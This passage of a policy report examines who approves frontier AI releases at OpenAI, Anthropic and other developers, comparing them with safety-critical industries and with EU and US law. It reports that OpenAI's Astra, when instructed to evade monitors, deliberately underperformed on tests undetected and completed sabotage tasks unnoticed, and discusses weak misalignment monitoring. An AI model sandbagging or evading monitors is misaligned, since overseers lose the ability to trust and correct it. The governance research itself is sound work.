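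OpenAI also monitors the model's written reasoning for signs that it is about to do something unauthorised. But OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI pointed out that these results came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke security restrictions less often than the previous model. Whoever accepted the risk therefore had to decide whether better behaviour made up for weaker monitoring, even though OpenAI relied partly on that monitoring to assess the behaviour.

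### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule

The Preparedness Framework called for OpenAI to "halt further development" when a model became Critical in cybersecurity, until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, but it did not, and the April 2025 version still applied when it released Astra.

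Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI therefore improvised safeguards when it needed them, instead of applying standards it had already agreed on. OpenAI can reasonably reply that it slowed its work at considerable cost, set stricter requirements as soon as it suspected a problem, and announced the Critical finding only when it believed adequate safeguards were in place.

But that timing meant the rule had very little effect. If the duty to halt began with the formal finding, it had ended by the time OpenAI announced the finding, because the company declared the safeguards adequate in the same post. The *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a more cautious practice, in which OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. By that standard, the duty began on 7 August, and OpenAI continued some work with Astra under its new controls. Whether that broke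 the rule depends on whether the controls it listed that day count as a specified Critical standard.

OpenAI wrote the rule and also decides what it means. The Qualified Person in a medicines factory has less freedom, because the regulator sets the limits in advance. A revised framework could reduce this difference by stating what a Critical model must have before development continues, and who decides whether it meets those requirements. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's newer account of its methods, dates from November 2026 and is organised around safeguards at each stage, from isolated research environments to monitoring after release.

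### The name missing from the Astra decision

None of OpenAI's August and September announcements about Astra names the person who accepted its risk. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, vice-president of research, and Fouad Matin, a researcher, who both briefed reporters, but does not describe either as approving the release.

The system card comes closest to identifying who made the decision. It attributes the decision to the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient. Under Appendix B, "leadership" means Altman, the chief executive, or a person he designated, and OpenAI has not published the name of any such person. The passage does not mention whether any member of the group disagreed or whether the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the release.

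Publishing the name of the person who approved a release can be useful even when everyone knows who runs the company. A chief executive is responsible for everything in a general way, and as Thompson observed of politicians, leaders who take responsibility in that way seldom suffer much for it. A named person would find it harder to disown a statement that they had read the Safeguards Report, considered the weaker monitoring and accepted the remaining risk.

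A person known to have approved a model with these abilities might receive threats, which is a reason to keep the name from the public. OpenAI could still give the name and the written reasons to a regulator and to the Safety and Security Committee. It may already give them to the committee.

### The staff who supply the evidence

A chief executive who decides about a model like Astra depends on staff who test it thoroughly and report bad results. In August 2026, the month OpenAI was assessing Astra, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had dissolved its Preparedness team, which had worked on the severe risks the framework covers. Three months earlier, OpenAI had listed the Head of Preparedness among the officers who could propose changes to its new framework. The head of safety systems, who was also on that list, announced his departure days before the attack on Hugging Face,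 according to Not For Private Gain.

Dissolving the team did not change the approval path, which runs through the Safety Advisory Group. The same people could do the same tests in other departments, and might influence engineers more by working alongside them. The danger is that severe risks become one duty among many for several managers, and no manager's full-time job. Before the Nimrod crash, the Ministry of Defence made a similar change when it abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF.

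On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said that the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of Korbak's job. Forkast reports that Korbak had also publicly expressed concern about the decline in Astra's monitorability, but this does not show that the concern led to the dismissal.

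The dispute is hard to judge without knowing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company that builds models capable of breaking into well-protected systems has good reasons to control information about its weaknesses, and a researcher can be right about a danger and still break a reasonable rule. But OpenAI investigated the conduct of people whose work included finding fault with its models, and the public has only the company's summary of its findings.

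The effect on their colleagues may matter more than who was right. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. The Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a suspected violation, and OpenAI promises to investigate, but this does little to reassure someone who is unsure whether describing a bad test result to an outside evaluator would itself be a violation. If staff become more guarded, the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive will receive weaker warnings, even though the written approval process is unchanged.

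In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced more formal arrangements for outside evaluators. METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company, with protocols for discussions with employees and for resolving disputes. Clear permission to answer an assessor's questions would give staff some protection, provided it covers bad news their managers would rather keep inside the company.

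## Anthropic: joint approval by the chief executive and a named officer

Anthropic requires both its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer to approve its main assessments of catastrophic risk, whereas OpenAI's chief executive can decide alone. The Responsible Scaling Officer is a member of staff, and the post is probably the closest any AI company has come to a release duty holder.

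The officer's duties come from Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy is voluntary and covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence.

### What the officer does

The officer approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions" on the basis of the company's risk assessments. Since these include development decisions, the officer could in principle refuse to let a training run continue, as well as refuse a release.

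The officer also reviews major contracts. Suppose a large customer wants a model without its usual biology filters, and the sales team is about to promise one. If the officer checks the contract before the team commits, Anthropic can still easily say no, whereas refusing once the model is ready would mean breaking an agreement.

The officer must also make sure that the policy has enough staff and money, and make "judgment calls" on what it means, which are unavoidable in a field that changes this fast. The policy does not define which decisions are "relevant", so the officer largely decides which ones need the officer's approval. The officer and the chief executive also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting a separate trust. A British military duty holder has no such influence over the rules, because the Military Aviation Authority writes them.

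Finally, the officer receives reports of suspected policy violations. Staff can file these anonymously, and can go instead to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, one of the possible recipients must be a board member. The board hears about all reports every quarter, including those the company could not substantiate. In March 2026 Anthropic published an expanded reporting policy that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

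### A co-founder with a $20 billion stake

The current policy does not name the officer. Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, was taking over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who had held the post during the policy's first year. The company's list of revisions does not confirm that Kaplan still has the job. By contrast, a bank regulated in Britain has to tell its regulators what each senior manager is responsible for.

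Both men are very rich. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that each of the seven founders owns 1.4% to 1.5% of the company. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* values the stakes at the $83 share price from Anthropic's November 2026 stock-market listing. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the pledges are not legally binding.

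A chief science officer presumably wants the research to advance, and a founder's fortune depends on the company keeping up with its competitors. The arrangement therefore lacks the separation from cost and schedule that the Columbia investigators wanted at NASA.

The financial incentive does not always favour release. When Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying its next model, its shares rose by about 7%, which would add roughly $1.4 billion to a $20 billion stake. A billionaire co-founder is also hard to intimidate because they do not need the salary, whereas Allan McDonald risked his career when he refused to sign for Challenger's boosters. Each founder also has the same single vote as the chief executive, Dario Amodei, in the company that will control most shareholder decisions. An officer recruited from outside would depend less on Anthropic's success but would be much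 easier to dismiss.

### From draft to approval

The two executives jointly approve Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released, and any internal models it thinks pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. Staff specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then check the draft for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.

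The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the officer for "final review and approval". They decide whether the assessment is adequate and settle any resulting plans for development or deployment. The report must explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, and why. This resembles the British test of whether a risk is tolerable, but the policy has no general equivalent of ALARP. Its closest provision is a promise to make "a significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and costs no more to implement, and even then Anthropic need not delay a model.

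After approving a report, the two executives must promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decisions and the internal comments. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trust as an independent body whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board's directors. At least 200 employees see the complete report, and the public gets a redacted version.

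The board and the trust normally learn of a decision after others have made it, but both must explicitly approve a Risk Report if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the danger that Anthropic's model adds to that already present from other companies' models. Suppose a new model would give a small group a 2% chance of making a dangerous pathogen, but a competitor already sells a model that gives them the same chance. The new model's marginal risk may be close to zero even though its absolute risk is high.

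Involving more people makes sense here because the marginal risk argument could justify releasing almost anything once one careless company has gone first. The policy does not specify who decides whether marginal risk has played a "major role". Since the officer interprets the policy, an officer who wanted to avoid the extra approval could write the report to make the comparison with competitors look minor.

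The trust gained other powers in April 2026. It can request an outside review of a Risk Report, the reviewers need its approval, and it is entitled to regular briefings. It still cannot stop an ordinary release under the policy, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can require a halt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubts that the trust would act as a safety body and reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

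### Releases between reports

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model. If it releases a model between reports that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis. The policy does not specify joint approval for that analysis. The safeguard for a particular release is therefore the officer's general duty to approve relevant deployment decisions, whereas a Qualified Person signs for every batch of medicine.

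The rules for internal use are looser. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally may pose significantly greater risks of automating research or of misalignment, which means pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must then discuss how it decided to deploy the model internally and whether the decision still looks reasonable, so this review comes after deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, describes a review process before internal deployment, but the policy does not require the two executives to sign for each model before staff start using it.

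### If one approver refuses

The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the officer. The natural reading is that a report needs both approvals, so either of them can block it, which would give the officer a real right to refuse. But the chief executive could argue that the policy allows the company to act on the chief executive's decision in a deadlock, and the text doesn't clearly rule this out.

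The British military and NASA have written procedures for such disputes. At Anthropic, a dispute would presumably go to the board, where Amodei has a seat, but the policy does not require anyone to take it there.

The board might not learn of a refusal. The duty to send the decision and the internal comments to the board and the trust begins only once the two executives have approved a report. If the officer refused in March and the chief executive persuaded them to approve in April, the board could receive a report with two approvals and no mention of the refusal. A long deadlock would be easier to notice, because Anthropic has to publish a report at least every six months.

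The policy also does not specify who appoints the officer, what qualifications they need or who can remove them. If the chief executive can replace the officer, doing so would be a simpler way to deal with a refusal than overriding it. Anthropic could close most of these gaps by adding a paragraph that requires any refusal to be reported in writing to the board and the trust, and allows only the board to remove the officer.

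### From fixed conditions to published judgements

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

The October 2024 version kept the commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, but gave the company more room for judgement. Instead of running tests fixed in advance, staff had to argue that a model was far enough below a threshold for the existing safeguards to be adequate. If it was not, the company had to move to a stricter standard. If the company could not do so at once, this older rule already allowed a temporary substitute, requiring it to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*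 as it stood in May 2025.

In May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed the security standard itself, so that it no longer had to protect models against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it applied that standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It said that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. That may well be right, but the change shows that a company can comply with its own rule by loosening it.

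On 24 February 2026, version 3 replaced this system. The policy still lists capability thresholds, and beside each it sets out what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide recommendations unless others do too. The decision to go ahead now depends on the judgement in the Risk Report.

Anthropic gives two main reasons. If a careful company pauses while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company loses the ability to do safety research on the best models. The thresholds had also become hard to apply, and a strict rule is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that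 ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
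- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that it is safe. Anthropic must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

The most likely situation falls between the two. Several companies have similar models, and at least one of them is careless or will not show what it does. In that case, the policy commits Anthropic only to "strongly consider" a delay.

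One objection to version 3 is that it dropped the promise to pause just as the promise was becoming harder to keep. Anthropic's reason for dropping it also looks like the excuse Dennis Thompson rejected, that someone else would have done the same. Its argument is stronger than that excuse, because Anthropic claims that stopping alone would make the world more dangerous, not merely achieve nothing. But this is a prediction about competitors that outsiders can hardly check, and it comes from people who profit if others believe it. Broader criticism has grown since, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months. Some of them argue that it has pushed the industry closer to AI systems that build their own successors.

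The rewrite also weakened the officer's position, which seems to me the more serious problem for anyone who wants the post to work. Under the old policy, an officer who refused to approve a model could point to a missing safeguard, much as a Qualified Person can point to an impurity above the limit. Now the officer has to persuade the chief executive that the benefits do not justify the risks, and reasonable people can disagree about that for months.

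### Who withheld Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its hacking abilities. This is the best-known case of a developer withholding a finished model.

Anthropic presented this as the company's decision and does not appear to have named the people who made it. Under the policy, the officer likely approved the plan, since it was a major deployment decision. There is no public evidence that the officer insisted on the restriction, or that anyone at Anthropic had wanted a general release.

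The policy probably did not require the restriction. Its thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Five days before the announcement, Anthropic had made explicit in version 3.1 that it could pause development or deployment even when the policy did not require it, though it described this as a clarification. The Mythos case therefore shows that Anthropic's leaders will give up some sales when worried about a model. It is much weaker evidence about joint approval, because nobody outside the company knows whether the two approvers ever disagreed.

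The same is true of the delay in November 2026. Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He wanted time to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, and said the delay could grow if progress by January was poor. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay, and quotes his comment that six weeks is "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, but Amodei had announced a delay in starting to train one.

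Amodei also promised to try a 14-day wait after training any model that "advances the frontier", before Anthropic uses it in research to make later models more capable. He suggested that a law might require 60 to 90 days. A fixed wait helps the officer because testers get time without having to find a problem first. But two weeks is short for a model whose worst behaviour may show up only after long use.

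### What outsiders can do

The August Risk Report argues that the danger from misaligned models is low because the models probably cannot do much harm in secret, the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to cause much harm, and Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment. If it has missed some, the report rates the safeguards "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

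METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples, which Anthropic left out of the public version, that made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

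This agreement is uncomfortable for the two people who approved the report. If the models are safe mainly because of what they cannot do, the conclusion weakens with every more capable model, and the people approving the next report would need better evidence than METR found in this one. An approver who read only the conclusion, "low risk", would miss how much it depends on the models' limits.

The chief executive and the officer had already approved the report when METR's review appeared about two months after it, so METR could not have stopped them. The policy requires an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the report for themselves. Reviewers get a nearly complete copy within a week of the board receiving the report and have 30 days to comment. They may publish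 their criticism, apart from confidential details, but the company does not have to wait for it. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished before the board and trust see a report, and may require this later.

Evaluators who work inside the company could raise problems earlier. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators with "employee-like access", and he reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that work with them has begun. An evaluator who finds a serious flaw the night before a release can tell the officer, and perhaps later the public, but the pledge gives evaluators no power to block the release.

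The access could still strengthen the officer, who otherwise depends on evidence from colleagues whose work is at stake. An officer who refuses would be in a better position with an independent evaluator's finding than with only a private doubt, and a chief executive who overrode both the officer and the evaluator would have more to explain. This would help only if the evaluators could reach the board and the trust without going through the two executives. A power to stop a release would have to come from a change in the policy or from an outside supervisor.

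## Other AI developers and what the law asks of them

Anthropic's requirement for a second approver is unusual. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Amazon also have safety frameworks, but none of them names the person who approves a release, and xAI's does not identify that person's position.

### Who approves releases at five other developers

| Developer | Who decides | Name or title | Who can refuse |
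|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A "Launch Review forum" | Name of the forum only | The forum; no individual has a stated right |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives | Titles | Those executives |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer, or the Director of Alignment and Risk with that officer's approval | Titles | The Chief AI Officer; the director can decline, but the officer can approve instead |
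| xAI | Not stated | Neither | Not stated |
| Amazon | "Senior leadership" | Neither | Senior leadership; testers can only report |

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows a public release only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. It does not identify that function. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", so the forum is presumably the governance function. Google does not list the forum's members or say whether one objection is enough to stop a launch. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) urged the company to establish clear decision-making authority and an executive risk officer.

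Google requires the same approval before "high-risk" internal deployment of models that might evade human oversight or greatly speed up AI research, although many developers have treated internal use as a private matter. For a model that might help someone make a weapon, Google requires approval only before external release.

Meta is more specific about who decides. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, the Chief AI Officer "or" the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to approve a model, order more tests or require more safeguards. A later passage makes deployment subject to the Chief AI Officer's approval, so the director probably cannot release a model alone. But the Chief AI Officer can apparently approve one without the director, so a director's refusal could be bypassed, as Allan McDonald's was at Thiokol when his boss signed instead.

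The Chief AI Officer also supervises the director and is supposed to make sure the director has enough staff, money and computing power. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) identified the officer as Alexandr Wang, who led the laboratory that built the model Meta released that month. Wang therefore had the final say over models his own staff had built. Meta is also developing a protocol for reporting breaches of the framework, and every report would eventually reach the Chief AI Officer. The framework contains no exception for reports about that officer.

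xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) allows the company to proceed only if it determines that a model's risks are acceptable, but does not specify who determines this. It mentions "risk owners" only in a section on handling incidents.

### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025 the research group SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which compared twelve companies' frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, from 0% if it did not mention the subject to 100% if its treatment was exemplary. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed all the results.

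Anthropic came top with 34% overall, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and the median was 18%. The results on decision-making were uneven:

- **Go/no-go decisions:** Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for their procedures. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were among six that scored 75%, while xAI scored 10%.
- **Risk ownership:** Microsoft scored 75% for giving designated executives authority over risk. Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia scored 50%, and the other nine scored 25% or less.
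- **Executive risk officer:** Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Three companies scored 25% and eight scored zero.

Companies were evidently better at describing how they make a decision than at saying who makes it. Amazon scored 75% for its go/no-go procedure even though it identifies the approver only as "senior leadership". The researchers acknowledge that they checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not how good it was. They also looked only at the frameworks, so a company with a strict but unpublished procedure would have scored badly.

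Even in Anthropic's case, the researchers could not tell whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to check other people's. Banks and other companies usually separate these jobs, because someone who helped make a decision is poorly placed to challenge it.

The scores are also becoming dated, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all revised their frameworks since. Meta's 15% for governance would probably rise now that its framework specifies two posts. Google's 12% might not rise much, since Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the governance section that Google added in April as "thin". SaferAI had also helped G42, an Emirati developer that it ranked third, to write its framework.

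### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act places its duties on the company that provides a model, not on the people who work there. The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risk, and can show they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

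Under that chapter, a company decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, allows a safety margin, and proceeds only if it finds the model's risks acceptable. xAI's framework follows this wording closely, which may explain why it describes the decision without specifying who makes it.

The code is more detailed about responsibility within the company. It presumes that a signatory has met its commitment if it divides the work in four:

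- A board committee or another independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
- Executives who run activities such as research and product development own the risks that these create.
- At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work, and must not also run the activities that create the risk.
- Internal or external auditors check that the system works.

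The third job has some of the independence that the Columbia investigators wanted at NASA, but the code does not give the monitoring executive a veto. The executives who own the risk also want to finish the product. They could proceed over the monitor's objection without breaking the code, as long as the company had properly found the risk acceptable.

For each model, a signatory must report to the European Commission's AI Office why it considers the risk acceptable and how it reached the decision, but it does not have to name the person who decided. OpenAI's compliance document similarly makes an Irish company responsible.

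The Act gave the Commission the power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, but the Act provides no fine for the executive who approved the model. It is too early to know whether the Commission will check if the monitoring executive shown on an organisation chart has any influence.

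### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the company chooses who makes decisions. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, although SaferAI's researchers note that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

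New York came closer to requiring a responsible person. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required developers to designate senior staff to ensure compliance and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that replaced its central provisions with rules modelled on California's.

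The final version of the Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act does not require any individual to accept the risk of a release.

Companies can also face ordinary negligence claims. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that American courts may hold a company to what is reasonable, even if its whole industry does less. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a breach of the duty of care because a tugboat had no working radio, even though going without one was common. By the same reasoning, a court might ask why a developer had nobody independent sign off on a dangerous model. However, somebody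 would first have to be harmed, and the claim would normally be against the company.

### Proposals in Congress

The main frontier AI bill in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, put forward in July. It would make large developers explain how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally, but would not require a named person to make that decision.

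The bill would, however, require signatures from outsiders. An independent auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its framework, and the lead auditor would sign the results. The largest developers would also need a licensed organisation to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. That organisation's lead assessor would have to certify that the report was accurate, left out nothing material and came from people without conflicts of interest. No officer of the developer would have to certify anything comparable, and the company would have to name only three staff to the government, as points of contact.

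The annual audit requirement could still help a release duty holder, because the audit must examine the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework. If a company had given someone the right to refuse a release and then bypassed them, a good auditor should notice. The company would have to publish the audit report, though it could redact parts.

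The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a renewable final order 90 days. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one, or directed somebody else to, could go to prison for up to ten years. This is the bill's only serious personal penalty, and it would not apply to an executive who carelessly accepted a risk but defied no order. British regulators, by contrast, can fine a senior bank manager for failing to take reasonable steps.

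Anthropic has circulated a rival draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. A federal judge would decide whether to halt the model (BagheeraAltered, *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, 2026).

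News reports about Anthropic's leaked draft bill mention no named officer, executive certification or personal penalty, but the reports are summaries of a longer text. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill could make it legally harder than it is today to prevent a dangerous release. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after the criticism.

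### Refusing to sign and reporting a danger

The EU, California and New York rules do not require an individual to accept the risk of a release, and neither does the FRONTIER Act. A company could still voluntarily give someone that role. If that person refused to sign, their protection would depend largely on employment law.

Suppose a safety director in San Francisco refuses to sign off on a new model because staff skipped a test that the company's published framework includes. SB 53 requires the company to follow that framework, so the release would probably be illegal. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which applies to employers generally, forbids retaliating against an employee for refusing to take part in something that would break the law, so the director would have a strong case if the company retaliated.

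Suppose that staff ran every test and the model passed, but the director refuses to sign off because they believe the framework tests for the wrong dangers. The release is lawful, so section 1102.5 does not protect the refusal. A release duty holder would be most valuable in this situation, because nobody else in the process is likely to object. A company can even narrow the protection unintentionally by writing a vague framework, which makes it harder to show that any release would violate it.

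SB 53's whistleblower section protects reporting rather than refusal. It covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, a description that would fit the director. They may report a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The report can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list does not include private evaluators such as METR. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

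The director would therefore be wise to refuse in writing and give a manager the reasons, since the memo could count as a protected report. If the company then dismissed the director, and the director showed that the memo had contributed to the dismissal, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the director even without the memo. It might argue that it did so because the director refused to do the job, not because of the warning in the memo. A court would then have to separate the refusal from the warning, which would be difficult when both were in the same document.

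Meta's planned protocol has a similar limit. It would protect employees who "decline to engage in unlawful conduct", but not those who decline to approve a lawful release they think is too dangerous. In the EU, the AI Act extends the general whistleblowing directive to people who report violations of the Act, but protection for refusing to sign would have to come from each country's employment law.

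New York offers the best protection, through section 740 of its Labor Law rather than the RAISE Act. Section 740 protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the activity is legal. A director working in New York could use it to defend a refusal to approve a lawful but dangerous model. However, OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco. A court might also doubt that a small chance of an enormous disaster is "specific" enough.

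The FRONTIER Act contains no whistleblower protection. It would override some state laws on AI developers' disclosures, audits and incident reports, but would leave general laws such as section 740 and section 1102.5 in place. SB 53's whistleblower section is more likely to be overridden than those general laws because it applies specifically to AI developers. It would probably still survive, since the bill overrides rules about what developers must report and this section protects employees who choose to report.

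## How a duty holder could work inside an AI company

The table compares the people whose agreement mattered in the five industrial cases with those who approve releases at OpenAI and Anthropic. The NASA row covers the technical authorities the agency set up after losing Columbia, and the Ajax row covers the senior people who vouched for the vehicle in 2025.

| Case | Who appoints them | What they see | What they can stop | Who can override them | What protects them | What they risk |
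|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK military aviation | Service chief; regulator endorses the lower two tiers | Safety case, plus advice from their own specialists | Routine flying | Nobody directly, for routine flying; a commander on operations | Separate safety chain; recorded objections | Prosecution for carelessness |
| Ajax | No risk owner publicly identified | Briefings that left out past injuries | An exercise under way; unclear who could have prevented it | Unclear | Nothing published | Their post |
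| NASA | Headquarters, outside the programme | Engineering data and readiness reviews | A programme's acceptance of a serious risk | The administrator | Separate funding; formal dissent process | Their career |
| Medicines | The company; UK regulator can bar them | Production records, fault reports, laboratory results | Sale of a batch | Nobody, but another Qualified Person could certify it | Legal need for a certificate; little job protection | Suspension; prosecution in the worst cases |
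| UK banking | The bank, usually with a regulator's approval | Reports from staff and suppliers | Nothing by right | The bank can simply proceed | A record of their objection | Fines; prison in extreme cases |
| OpenAI | The chief executive signs or picks the signer | Test and safeguards reports; advisory group's recommendation | Any release | The board; the safety committee can halt a release | The chief executive's own authority | No personal penalty in the framework |
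| Anthropic | Not stated | Draft Risk Report and colleagues' comments | "Relevant" development and deployment decisions | No stated rule | Nothing specific to a refusal | No personal penalty in the policy |

### Where a refusal held

Few refusals in these cases stopped people who wanted to go ahead. A Qualified Person's refusal is effective because hardly anyone else can lawfully sign the certificate. The people at NASA who doubted Starliner prevailed because nobody could show that its thrusters were safe, and because another capsule was available.

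Independence does not ensure that someone can stop a decision. The two officials who voted against launching Discovery worked outside the shuttle programme. They could object openly and keep their careers, but they were still overruled. Personal penalties are an even poorer sign of the power to refuse, since British regulators can fine bank managers who have no right to refuse anything.

An AI company that wants refusals to hold should therefore start by ensuring that nobody else can sign in the duty holder's place, and by requiring whoever wants to release a model to show that it is safe enough. If the duty holder refuses, the company usually has a fallback, because it can keep selling its previous model.

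### The proposal in *Who Can Say No?*

Rosenbacke and colleagues put three questions to anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

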